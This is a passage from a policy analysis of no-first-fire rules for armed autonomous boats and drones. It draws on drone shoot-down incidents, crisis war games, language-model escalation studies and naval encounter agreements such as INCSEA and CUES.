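The glider and the drones that crossed into Poland come closest to real autonomy because both steered themselves. The Polish case is more useful because Poland and its most powerful ally disagreed about whether the 19 crossings were intentional, even though the drones only followed a route. Armed drones that chose their own targets would be even harder to interpret.

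### Whether cheap losses invite more attacks

Rivals may attack uncrewed machines more often if losing one matters less than losing a crewed one. The best evidence comes from Iran. Hajizadeh said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying near the Global Hawk and had also entered Iranian airspace, but that the Guards chose not to hit it. According to Janes, he told an Iranian news agency that the goal was to warn the Americans. *Iran said it could have shot down a US plane* (Browne and Bozorgmehr, 2019) reports that an American official confirmed a P-8 was in the area, but in international airspace. A P-8 normally carries a crew of nine. Hajizadeh had good reason to present himself as merciful. But if he was telling the truth, Iran wanted to send a message and picked the drone because it was empty. Without the drone, Iran might have sent no message, or it might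 have fired at the P-8.

Iran had fired at a Reaper and missed a week before it shot down the Global Hawk. A week before that, Yemen's Houthis shot down another Reaper, and the United States blamed Iranian support. After the Black Sea incident, OSW warned that America's mild response would encourage Russia to repeat the tactic. Russian pilots did harass Reapers over Syria that summer and damaged some with flares. This fits the prediction, but Russian pilots had been flying dangerously close to crewed aircraft for years, so the mild response may not have caused it.

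Defenders have also been ready to shoot at uncrewed aircraft. In the same month as the Polish incursion, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, according to Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. NATO jets intercepted them and nobody fired, whereas NATO had shot down drones over Poland. The comparison is imperfect because the drones were heading inland during an air raid and the fighters were not, but it fits the national rules that make it easier to fire at uncrewed intruders. In February 2026 an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone approaching the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* in the Arabian Sea, although the US military described the drone's intent only as unclear. The two countries were at war within weeks, over much larger disputes.

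Nobody has published the rates at which crewed and uncrewed aircraft are attacked. Drones fly longer than crewed aircraft and go to more dangerous places, so they would suffer more attacks even if rivals treated both the same. A fair test would compare attacks per thousand hours flown near an adversary, with and without a crew. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, largely agrees with Leys that clashes may become more frequent but easier to back out of. The American response to the Reaper's loss partly fits this view. The United States backed down easily enough, but it did so by keeping its drones farther away, which probably meant fewer encounters for a while.

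## War games, simulations and survey experiments

In a war game, the organisers invent a crisis, give it to several groups of officers or officials, and change one detail for some of the groups. Real events don't allow this comparison, since nobody can rerun the Global Hawk incident with a pilot aboard to see whether Trump would still have cancelled the strike. The organisers learn what people who know the job would recommend, although the participants also know that nobody will die if they get it wrong.

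### Forces with different shares of machines

RAND, an American research institute, ran a game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which forces with different mixes of human and machine decision-makers confronted each other. Players signaled resolve by choosing among different autonomous settings for their systems. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation.

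If players treat autonomy as a signal, a government could threaten a rival by lifting a no-first-fire rule. During a crisis, it could announce that its patrol boats no longer need a human's approval to open fire. That would put pressure on the rival before anyone fired, but it would also bring back the risk of unintended escalation that the rule is meant to remove.

RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that switching to uncrewed forces may not look like a weaker commitment. These findings are in tension. Perhaps allies judge a protector's commitment by the ships it sends and enemies by the lives it is willing to risk, but one game isn't enough to establish that.

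RAND calls the report exploratory. The game makes it more believable that fast machines can escalate a conflict by accident, because it happened with people making the decisions. It doesn't show how often such escalation would happen, or whether the same players would have avoided it with slower machines.

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, ran war games of ground battles with remotely operated and autonomous vehicles. They studied how well the vehicles fought, so their games provide little evidence about the decision to start fighting.

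### The same aircraft with and without a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) starts from this contrast and tries to hold everything constant except whether the aircraft has a crew.

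Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, who formed seven teams. Each team played planners at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia is in a border dispute with an American ally. Katunia fires a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the ally's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg told four teams, chosen at random, that the aircraft was a Predator drone. He told the other three that it was an MC-12 plane whose crew of four had died.

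| Recommendation | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover or destroy the wreckage, or recover remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, threats or movements of forces instead of strikes | 4 | 0 |

Lin-Greenberg says seven games are too few for statistical inference, but the split is still striking. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only one time in 35.

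The discussions help to explain the result. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill for it. One team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". Players who had lost a crew talked about retaliation and never leaving the dead behind. But even they tried to limit the damage, for example by choosing targets where few Katunians were likely to die.

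Several players on the drone teams also worried that not responding to the loss would invite another attack. One team planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened to use force next time. Crewed escorts would put people back within range of the missiles, so a second incident could be more dangerous than the first.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. He varied whether the aircraft had a crew and, if so, whether the pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a crew, even if the pilot had survived.

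The officers surveyed seem to have cared about the attempt as well as whether anyone died, while the British RC-135 incident suggested that governments mainly care about deaths. Both findings can be true, since officers answering a survey, unlike governments, don't have to live with the consequences of an airstrike.

All the players and respondents were Americans with military backgrounds. Civilian leaders might weigh public opinion more heavily, and Chinese or Russian officers might react differently. Lin-Greenberg also warns that low stakes and compressed timelines can make players bolder than they would be in a real crisis. That boldness should affect both groups of teams, so the number of strikes is more doubtful than the difference between the groups.

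These results mostly support the idea that an owner following a no-first-fire rule can accept the first hit on a machine. If officers can lose a Predator without wanting to bomb anyone, they would probably react the same way to losing an uncrewed patrol boat. But in every version, a Katunian missile hit an unarmed American aircraft, the Americans had time to discuss it, and nobody had to decide how to respond to an autonomous weapon that had killed someone.

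### Conduct rules in a full crisis

CNAS and Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran an exercise that dealt directly with rules for uncrewed craft. The scenario was a South China Sea crisis six years in the future. Shugart, a retired submarine officer who convened the exercise, drew two conclusions in 2024.

Shugart suggests that the United States could benefit from unilaterally adopting conduct rules for uncrewed craft if China would not agree to them. An American declaration might encourage allies to follow and put some pressure on China. He accepts that it might also make China more suspicious, because the United States would be writing the rules.

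A navy gives up very little by following most conduct rules, such as keeping its drones at a safe distance, even if its rival ignores them. But if it tells its armed boats not to fire first, it may lose some of them. Shugart's conclusion therefore applies to a no-first-fire rule only where the boats are expendable.

Shugart's second conclusion is less encouraging, because he finds that conduct rules may stop working in a full crisis between the United States and China, when they would matter most. He suggests, however, that uncrewed craft could then provide a stabilising "half-rung" on what strategists often describe as a ladder, where each rung is more violent than the last. Sinking an empty patrol boat sends a stronger message than a diplomatic protest but is much less serious than sinking a frigate with 200 people aboard.

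A shoot-second posture could remove the step on the escalation ladder at which an uncrewed boat is attacked but nobody is killed, because a boat that returns fire by itself may kill sailors. Requiring human approval for every shot would preserve that step.

A government that believes attacking machines is less escalatory than attacking people also has a reason to fire first at a rival's machines. A no-first-fire rule wouldn't prevent such an attack as long as a human ordered it.

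Shugart's article reports no comparison between players who had conduct rules and players who did not, so it does not measure how much the rules helped. His conclusions deserve some weight as an experienced officer's judgement of what an exercise suggested.

### "Hold fire unless fired upon"

In one war game, the players' order form included something very close to a no-first-fire rule. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 people with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. (The conference version of the study reports 107 participants.) The teams played senior American officials during a crisis near Taiwan in 2026.

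In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group. They have fired light weapons at an American helicopter and missed, and the American commander has not fired back. He wants to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all his ships. The system can fire by itself or wait for a human, and players learn that full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat.

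Each team could select any combination of seven orders:

- fire at Chinese vessels close to the carrier group
- hold fire unless fired upon
- hold fire without the president's approval
- let the AI choose targets and fire
- let the AI choose targets but have a human fire
- have a human do both
- hold fire at all costs

The phrase "unless fired upon" in the second order is ambiguous in the same way as the word "first" in a no-first-fire rule. The militia had already shot at a helicopter before the players saw the form, so one team might think the condition had been met, while another might read it as applying to the next attack.

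Lamparth and colleagues varied the AI system's accuracy, the crew's training and, later in the game, China's behaviour. Some teams heard that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests, and others heard 95 to 99 per cent. China's behaviour had a statistically detectable effect on the human teams' choices, but accuracy and training did not.

The accuracy result is worrying if it means that experts ignored the figure. The scenario later mentions hundreds of incidents in three days. In 300 incidents, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time makes three mistakes, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time makes 90. But with only 24 teams in each of its two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It would have reliably detected only a very large change, such as the share of teams choosing an order rising from half to nearly nine in ten.

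CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a similar null result. In early 2023 its researchers ran randomised crisis games that varied how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its forces, and they observed no effect on the players' strategies. The two studies hint that experts pay more attention to what a rival seems to want than to the quality of anyone's software. If that is right, announcing a no-first-fire rule might reassure a rival mainly by showing good intentions, and the rule's technical details might matter less.

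In the second half of Lamparth and colleagues' game, an American destroyer in the AI-enabled defence network opens fire on the militia boats and kills many people, including fishermen. This happens whatever the team recommended, from holding fire at all costs to automatic fire.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 article by a journalist who played a later version of the game, describes the same device. In the autumn 2025 session, the journalist's team played Chinese leaders who had a system that had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group kept the final decision to fire with a human, however dangerous the crisis became. In the journalist's game, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans.

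The script is a reasonable way to study what leaders do after an accident, and faulty code could ignore a human. But the script makes the game useless for finding out whether the order to hold fire prevents accidents. The players' preference is still interesting because they accepted the slower setting even though the organisers had assured them that the system was reliable. However, the players were Washington staffers in a conference room, and military commanders in battle might be less patient.

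### When a machine kills and its owner calls it an accident

The theory of unintended escalation depends on how the victim responds to a machine's mistaken shot. The Hoover games put players on the side that fired. The organisers wrote the other side's reaction, with Chinese social media users demanding punishment in one version and American politicians demanding retaliation in the other. Those reactions are plausible, but they are assumptions, not results of the games.

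Lin-Greenberg's survey asked officers to respond as the side that had lost an aircraft. It varied who was in the aircraft, but not who or what had fired at it, and it did not test how they would respond to a claim that the shot was an accident. So it can't show whether officers would forgive a malfunctioning machine more readily than a nervous gunner. The public might also react differently from officers.

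People may be less angry at a machine because it had no malice, or angrier at a government that let a machine decide. An accident that happened because nobody was in control may also seem worse than one that happened despite somebody's best efforts. A survey could test this much more cheaply than a war game, as long as it varied the shooter and the excuse separately.

### Language models as crisis players

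Some researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These studies test the advice or strategic choices a model produces when given a description of a crisis, not the firing logic of a patrol boat, which may not use a language model.

In the best-known early study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had agents based on five models play a simulated conflict. According to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

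In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of newer models in simulated nuclear crises. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulations. League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran their own small test, in which the models avoided war in a border dispute even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models began using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

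League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their set-up differed from Payne's in another way too, because their models could propose any move, while Payne's chose from a menu. They acknowledge that they don't know which difference mattered. Still, their result suggests that some of the alarming figures may reflect the goals and options that researchers gave the models.

Researchers also disagree about how training affects escalation. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, the most escalatory of the five models was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to adjust a model's answers. Payne, as War on the Rocks reports, suspects that this method makes models more escalatory. The study is weak evidence against his view because it included only one model without this training.

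Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan game to three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. All three chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the human teams did. When the instructions included the president's priorities from the game, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation last, GPT-4 chose "hold fire unless fired upon" about 24 percentage points less often, and the oldest model became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Describing every simulated player as a pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the models' choices.

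A cautious adviser may not produce a peaceful outcome either. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, compares AI advice with the decisions of a human team in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis. The AI's recommendations were more defensive than the decisions of the humans, who were more willing to threaten force and escort ships through the strait. China invaded only in the version with the AI. This could easily be chance, but a rival may still read restraint as weakness, which is also a risk for a no-first-fire rule.

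### Whether removing people calms a crisis

Lin-Greenberg's players responded more calmly when there was no crew to avenge, while RAND's players lost control of escalation when machines acted quickly. These results are compatible because the machines were doing different things in the two studies.

| Study | What varied | What the machine did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Players chose their autonomy settings | Acted at machine speed | Inadvertent escalation |
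| Lin-Greenberg | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | Was an unarmed target | Strikes only after the loss of a crew |
| Shugart | No comparison reported | Served as a lower-stakes target or tool | Rules may fail, but machines may steady a crisis |
| Lamparth and colleagues | AI accuracy, training and China's behaviour | Killed people by mistake | Only China's behaviour had a detectable effect on human teams |
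| CSIS | A rival's level of AI | Supported the rival's forces | No observable effect on strategy |

Lin-Greenberg studied attacks on uncrewed targets, with people deciding how to respond. In RAND's game, machines also handled some of the response. A Predator drone can't escalate after a missile hits it, so its owners can take as long as they like to decide what to do. An armed autonomous boat is also uncrewed, so its owner can accept its loss more easily than that of a crewed ship, but it may have fired back before its owner hears about the attack.

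Removing people can also change how often clashes begin. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make clashes more frequent but less intense. He reports elsewhere that another of his war games supported the claim about frequency, as players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation. His work shows mild responses to each drone loss, but it also suggests that there would be more losses.

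In Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), Lin-Greenberg describes players who could send either a crewed B-2 bomber or a similar uncrewed aircraft. Some chose the crewed one because it showed "skin in the game", and many teams asked for both. This agrees with RAND's finding that crewed forces may deter better. A rival might therefore be tempted to test a force of uncrewed boats, even if each test ended without escalation.

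The evidence for calmer responses is stronger than the evidence for faster escalation, because Lin-Greenberg used comparison groups and backed them up with a survey. His results are a good reason to patrol with an unarmed drone instead of a crewed aircraft, but they are much less informative about the harder case of a drone that is armed and allowed to fire.

### An experiment on the rule itself

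None of these studies varied a no-first-fire rule. Lamparth and colleagues let players choose an order that resembled one, but teams that choose to hold fire are probably more cautious in other ways too. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign which games have it.

Researchers could set a war game at the disputed reef. Two teams of four officers would sit in separate rooms, each controlling a crewed frigate and several armed patrol boats. In half the games, the boats could open fire by themselves when their software classified an approach as hostile. In the other half, they would follow the self-defence version of the no-first-fire rule. Communication links would fail and sensors would raise false alarms at the same rates in both halves.

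The organisers must not script the first shot, because they mainly want to measure how often it happens. They should record how often shooting starts without an order from either team, how many people die and whether the teams stop it. In some games they should also secretly tell one team to launch a surprise attack. A rule that prevents accidents would not be worth adopting if it led to the loss of the fleet, and only these games would show that risk.

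In a second variation, the organisers would tell some teams that the other side's boats follow the rule, and tell the others nothing. This would show whether the rule works only by restraining machines or also by making people less nervous. The organisers could also let teams cheat, since a real government could.

The main obstacle is the number of players needed. Suppose that unordered shooting broke out in 40 per cent of games without the rule and 20 per cent with it. The organisers would need slightly more than 80 games of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Those games would require about 1,300 officers, compared with the 28 people in Lin-Greenberg's seven games, and adding the surprise attacks or the second variation would require more.

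The boats' firing rules are software, so researchers could simulate thousands of encounters to find the situations in which two boats provoke each other. They would then need human teams only for the decisions that people would make. Language models could not simply replace those teams, because the results might reflect the models' tendencies or the way researchers had set up the game.

The cheapest first step would be a survey of military officers. They would read that a rival's patrol boat had killed three of their country's sailors. Half would learn that a person had fired, and half that the boat had fired by itself. Within each group, the accounts would also differ in whether the rival claimed an accident or said nothing, and in whether it had announced a no-first-fire rule beforehand. Respondents would then choose from Lin-Greenberg's five responses. A state would have a reason to adopt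 the rule publicly if the announcement made officers more willing to believe in a malfunction, but the announcement could make the first accident more dangerous if it made them feel deceived.

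## The record of agreements on military encounters

Since 1972, rival navies have had written agreements on how their ships and aircraft behave near each other. These agreements were made for crewed forces, but nobody has run an experiment on a no-first-fire rule, so the agreements' record is the best available guide to whether rivals would keep a similar rule for autonomous weapons.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

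In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier. Neither government wanted a war to start this way, and in May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA). Its main rules are:

- Ships must obey the international collision rules and stay well clear of the other side's ships, even when following them to watch them.
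- Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. They must not launch anything towards them or shine searchlights at their bridges.
- Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution. They must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop things dangerously close to them.
- Each side must give three to five days' notice of anything it plans on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

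The ban on aiming makes an approach easier to interpret. A gun turning towards a ship looks the same whether the gun's crew means to fire or only to frighten. If neither side aims guns only to frighten, a gun turning towards a ship is much better evidence of an attack.

Naval attachés exchange reports of incidents, and officers from the two navies meet every year to review them. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. They let one navy complain about a particular captain without its government making a public accusation.

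Shugart's 2024 CNAS report finds that INCSEA reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. In February 1988, for example, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The American ships were within 12 nautical miles of the Soviet coast and claimed a right to pass, which Moscow rejected. INCSEA covers only the high seas, so it could not settle that dispute.

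The evidence that INCSEA caused the improvement is decent but not conclusive. Relations were already warming in 1972, which may have made captains more careful. But American naval officials still valued the agreement in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again. The two fleets also shadowed each other closely in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 without firing, although fear of nuclear war probably did more to restrain them than the year-old agreement.

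### Later agreements in Asia

In April 2014, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States, China and Japan, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). It gives ships standard signals and radio phrases, and lists actions that a prudent commander would avoid, such as aiming a fire-control radar at another ship or aircraft. Japan and South Korea had adopted CUES before their radar dispute of 2018. It gave them a shared standard but no way to settle what the radar had done.

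The American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on encounters at sea in 2014 and added rules for encounters between aircraft in 2015. According to CNAS, Chinese warships have still made dangerously close approaches multiple times. In September 2018, one came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur*.

The two militaries have also met less reliably than the INCSEA navies did. China suspended their maritime safety talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. Shugart thinks Beijing treats military contacts as a reward for less hostile behaviour and deliberately raises the perceived risk of an incident to discourage American operations near China. If he is right, a rule that makes patrols feel safer would work against one of China's aims.

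The border accords between India and China come closest to a rule about firing. Their 1996 agreement bars either side from opening fire within two kilometres of the disputed line between their forces. In June 2020 soldiers fought there with clubs, stones and fists, and at least 24 died, but nobody fired a gun. CNAS suggests that the accords may have prevented a higher death toll. That September each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first gunfire on the border in 45 years.

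This is partly encouraging for a no-first-fire rule, because two nuclear powers went decades without firing guns at each other in a contested area, even during a deadly fight. But soldiers still fought, using weapons the rule did not cover. Autonomous boats under a narrow no-first-fire rule might likewise ram each other. The accords also show how one breach can weaken the rest. CNAS reports that both sides now regularly violate them and that some Indians consider them nearly meaningless.

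### Where uncrewed vessels fall outside

The law of the sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's marks, has a commissioned officer in command, and has a crew under military discipline. The uncrewed patrol boat at the reef meets the first two conditions but has no crew, and its only possible commander is ashore. INCSEA uses a similar definition. In the table below, the entries on CUES and the memoranda follow Shugart.

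| Agreement | What the clause covers | Effect on uncrewed vessels and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| INCSEA | Warships with an officer in command and a disciplined crew | The patrol boat does not fit the definition |
| INCSEA | "Manned" military aircraft | Drones are outside it |
| CUES | Warships, again by definition | It excludes uncrewed vessels. It mentions uncrewed aircraft but gives no way to communicate with uncrewed systems |
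| 2014 memorandum | Warships, by the memorandum's own definitions | It appears to exclude uncrewed ones |
| 2014 memorandum | No lights shone at a ship's bridge and no lasers at personnel | Nothing forbids blinding a boat's sensors, interfering with its systems or jamming its link |
| 2014 memorandum | No boarding or salvage of military vessels without consent | An excluded boat probably gets no protection |
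| 2014 memorandum | Communication on the usual radio frequencies | An uncrewed boat may have no equipment for this |
| 2015 supplement | Avoiding collisions between aircraft | It is ambiguous for drones and offers little guidance for when two drones meet |
| India-China accord, 1996 | Neither side shall open fire near the line | It covers machines, because it binds the two sides and does not mention crews |

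A government could try to bring its boat under INCSEA by classing it as a naval auxiliary, since the agreement's definition of that term doesn't mention a crew. This would work only if the other side accepted that reading.

These gaps have already mattered in two incidents. Shugart notes that the Russian pilots who harassed the American Reaper in 2023 would have violated INCSEA if the drone had been crewed. The glider that China seized in 2016 had no crew, so the clause on boarding and salvage probably did not cover it.

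The exclusion also means that INCSEA, read literally, does not forbid the uncrewed patrol boat to point its gun at a passing frigate, although it forbids the frigate to do the same to a crewed ship. The collision rules do cover uncrewed boats, because they apply to every kind of vessel on the high seas, but they were written for vessels with a master, a crew and a lookout who can see and hear. Shugart expects them to need amendments on lights, sound signals, distress calls and the responsibility of remote operators.

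### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre propose filling the gap with an "international autonomous incidents agreement". It would set common rules for how autonomous systems behave near other countries' forces, mainly in the air and at sea. States could tell each other before sending such systems into a disputed area. Their militaries could consult after an incident, and perhaps use a hotline during one. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

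Their model draws partly on prize law, which began in the 12th century. Captains were out of touch with their governments for long periods, so the rules had to settle in advance which ships they could attack, how ships should mark themselves and what happened to captured crews. An autonomous boat that has lost its communications link needs rules set in advance for the same reason.

Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that enforce themselves because breaking them hurts the state that does it. The ban on killing soldiers who surrender works this way, because an army that ignores it teaches its enemies to fight to the death. A no-first-fire rule is partly self-enforcing, since rivals have good reason to sink a country's boats on sight if those boats are known to shoot first. That risk will not worry a government planning a surprise attack, because it expects to win before its reputation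 matters.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states could keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes, places where territorial claims overlap, and other countries' exclusive economic zones. Exclusive economic zones can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, so this last exclusion would cover most of the South China Sea. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that incidents are most likely in the areas that states disagree about, and that a state that withdraws its machines may look as if it is giving up its claim. They think these exclusions would work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

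The proposed markings for autonomous systems would build on signals that militaries already use. A fighter pilot may tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, and the other pilot believes the signal because the missiles are visible. A light that means "a human is supervising this gun" offers no such visible evidence. States could instead reserve certain types of vehicle for certain behaviour, as they do with aircraft that cannot carry nuclear weapons. If one class of patrol boat never carried a gun, a rival captain who recognised the hull could relax, provided the owner had not secretly armed any of them.

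### Three steps towards new rules

Shugart's proposals are more cautious and build on existing agreements. In the first step, which needs no negotiation with China, the United States would declare that it will apply CUES and the two memoranda to its own uncrewed vessels and aircraft. In the CNAS version, nine other countries, including Japan, Australia and the Philippines, would announce matching measures for CUES. The declaration would reserve the right to suspend these measures at any time.

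The second step would be to agree with China on small amendments that explicitly extend the existing texts to uncrewed craft. Both sides would then follow current international guidance as far as practicable until the shipping and aviation authorities updated it.

A fuller accord would come last. According to CNAS and Shugart's later article, it could include:

- radio frequencies on which uncrewed craft can communicate with crewed ships and aircraft
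- a ban on blinding their navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or their control and communication systems
- a notice when a machine has "gone rogue" and its owner no longer controls it
- types of area where uncrewed craft may operate only unarmed
- a ban on uncrewed craft carrying nuclear weapons

The protection for control systems would help a no-first-fire rule because the rule depends on a human being able to authorise a shot, and a rival can prevent that by jamming the link. If both sides stopped jamming during peacetime encounters, an operator could usually watch the frigate and decide whether to fire.

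Shugart doubts that either side would accept permanent unarmed areas, so he imagines one or both militaries announcing them when tension rises. This means asking a navy to take the guns off its boats just when it is most worried about losing the boats. Either side could also exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban for as long as it liked. That makes the accord easier to sign but also to abandon, although a formal suspension would at least warn the other side.

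None of Shugart's measures controls who fires first. This fits his view that rules should cover things outsiders can check.

### Recognising a patrol, and faking one

These measures help because most peacetime approaches are harmless, and a captain who can explain the harmless ones can concentrate on the rest. In the earlier example, where one approach in 10,000 was an attack, an excellent classifier produced about 1,000 false alarms for every 99 real ones, so only 9 per cent of its alarms were real. If advance notices explained nine out of ten false alarms, about 100 false alarms would remain, and roughly half of the remaining alarms would be real.

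An attacker can send a notice too. If half the attackers announced a routine patrol first, a captain who trusted every notice would dismiss about 50 of the 99 real attacks. A notice is therefore a good reason to recheck an alarm, but not to ignore it. The other measures have similar weaknesses.

| Measure | What it tells a rival | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Marking for autonomy | Nobody aboard is making decisions | The owner may have changed the setting, and the mark shows which boats are safe to shoot at |
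| Working radio frequency | Someone may explain the boat's behaviour | A program may be answering, and a failed radio sounds like a refusal |
| Position broadcast | The boat is where its owner says it is | Someone else can broadcast a false position |
| Loss-of-control notice | Strange behaviour may be a fault | The owner may send it to excuse a deliberate attack |
| Unarmed area | A visible gun breaks the rule | Explosives inside the hull are invisible |

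In June 2021, public tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. Somebody had apparently fabricated the signals. A crew can answer a false report by radio, but an autonomous boat may not detect it.

Marking a machine as uncrewed may pose a harder problem. A light on the mast showing that nobody is aboard may prevent a misunderstanding but also invite an attack. Iran claimed that it chose to shoot down an American drone rather than a crewed plane nearby.

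Loss-of-control notices could build on existing signals. Under the collision rules, a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly shows two red lights, one above the other. American air traffic control has a transponder code, 7400, for drones that have lost their control link. Neither signal quite fits the patrol boat. It can still steer, so the red lights would be wrong, and the transponder code does not show whether its gun will fire. A notice might also encourage the frigate's crew to tow the boat away, but that would be better than leaving their captain to assume that somebody ordered the boat to head towards him.

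### What outsiders can check

According to Shugart's CNAS report, outsiders can often check where an uncrewed craft is, how it moves, how it behaves in routine encounters, what lights and markings it shows, and what it broadcasts. On some craft they can also see whether there are weapons. Because they can watch the machine but not read its code, they cannot readily check whether a person or a program is in control, or which rules of engagement it follows in extreme situations. Shugart's example is whether it will respond with lethal force to an attack or a close approach.

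A no-first-fire rule belongs almost entirely on the second list. Suppose a rival thinks the patrol boat is equally likely to hold its fire always or only until a crisis begins. A thousand peaceful encounters on routine patrols will not change those odds, because both kinds of boat would behave identically. Only an encounter during a crisis would show which kind it is, and that is when a wrong guess is most dangerous.

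A rival could test the boat by approaching fast or locking radar onto it. Militaries have their own reasons to do this. Shugart mentions "stimulative intelligence", which means provoking a reaction to study it. If the boat held its fire through many such tests, its no-first-fire rule would become somewhat more believable. But each test looks like the start of an attack, and the rival learns exactly how close it can come before the boat reacts.

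Inspecting the software would be no easier. An owner could load different settings after the inspectors had left, and inspectors who understood the code would also learn how to defeat the boat. States are already guarding against such demands. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Türkiye said for the record that the agreed text must not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript.

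China is a particularly difficult partner for verification. CNAS reports that Beijing tends to think inspections favour the stronger side and that trust must come before verification. Western governments usually hope that verification will create trust. China also prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones, which is a reason to amend CUES before the memoranda.

One way around the problem is to replace the hidden rule in a gun's software with a visible one. For example, a drone's camera can show whether the gun is covered or locked facing the stern. INCSEA similarly banned aiming rather than hostile intentions. Shugart's unarmed areas go further, because a boat without a gun cannot shoot first, whatever its software. These substitutes work for deck guns but not for missiles in closed launch tubes, and a covered gun cannot return fire quickly.

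Without such substitutes, a breach may go undetected until a weapon fires, and even the shot may not prove that the rule was broken. The victim can't tell whether an officer ordered the shot, which the rule allows, the software malfunctioned, or the owner had secretly removed the restriction. To show that it had kept the rule, the owner would have to admit ordering an attack. Most governments would rather blame a malfunction, so a long series of claimed malfunctions might be the only sign that a state was cheating.

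On the night of 4 August 1964, American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats, and the United States bombed North Vietnam in response. CNAS describes the attack as apparently imaginary, the product of bad weather, false radar returns and existing tension. If two states adopted a no-first-fire rule, one could similarly accuse the other of a breach that never happened. CNAS also warns that states may treat a violation as a justification for escalating, so a broken rule could do more harm than having no rule.

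### What a rule can do without proof

An agreement that cannot stop deliberate escalation can still help states that want to avoid a war with each other. In the CNAS report, Shugart argues that this is true of the United States and China. Chinese doctrine stresses "effective control" in a crisis, which includes not fighting an accidental war. INCSEA worked without the U.S. and Soviet navies inspecting each other's ships, because both wanted fewer collisions and could see whether the number was falling.

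INCSEA is only partly comparable to a no-first-fire rule. A captain who broke INCSEA did so in full view, often on camera, and the other navy could complain about a near miss before anyone died. A no-first-fire rule provides no such warning, because a boat with the wrong settings behaves correctly until it fires.

A no-first-fire rule keeps a state's own machines from starting a war the state does not want, whether or not anyone else believes the rule is real. Horowitz and Scharre make a similar point about nuclear weapons, that a government that wants firm human control for its own reasons need not wait until it can verify what others do. The rule can also reassure a rival, so that it is less tempted to fire first, but only if the rival believes the rule is real. A state that adopts the rule alone therefore gets the first benefit in full and perhaps a little of the second, at the risk of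 losing some boats.

### The talks in December 2026

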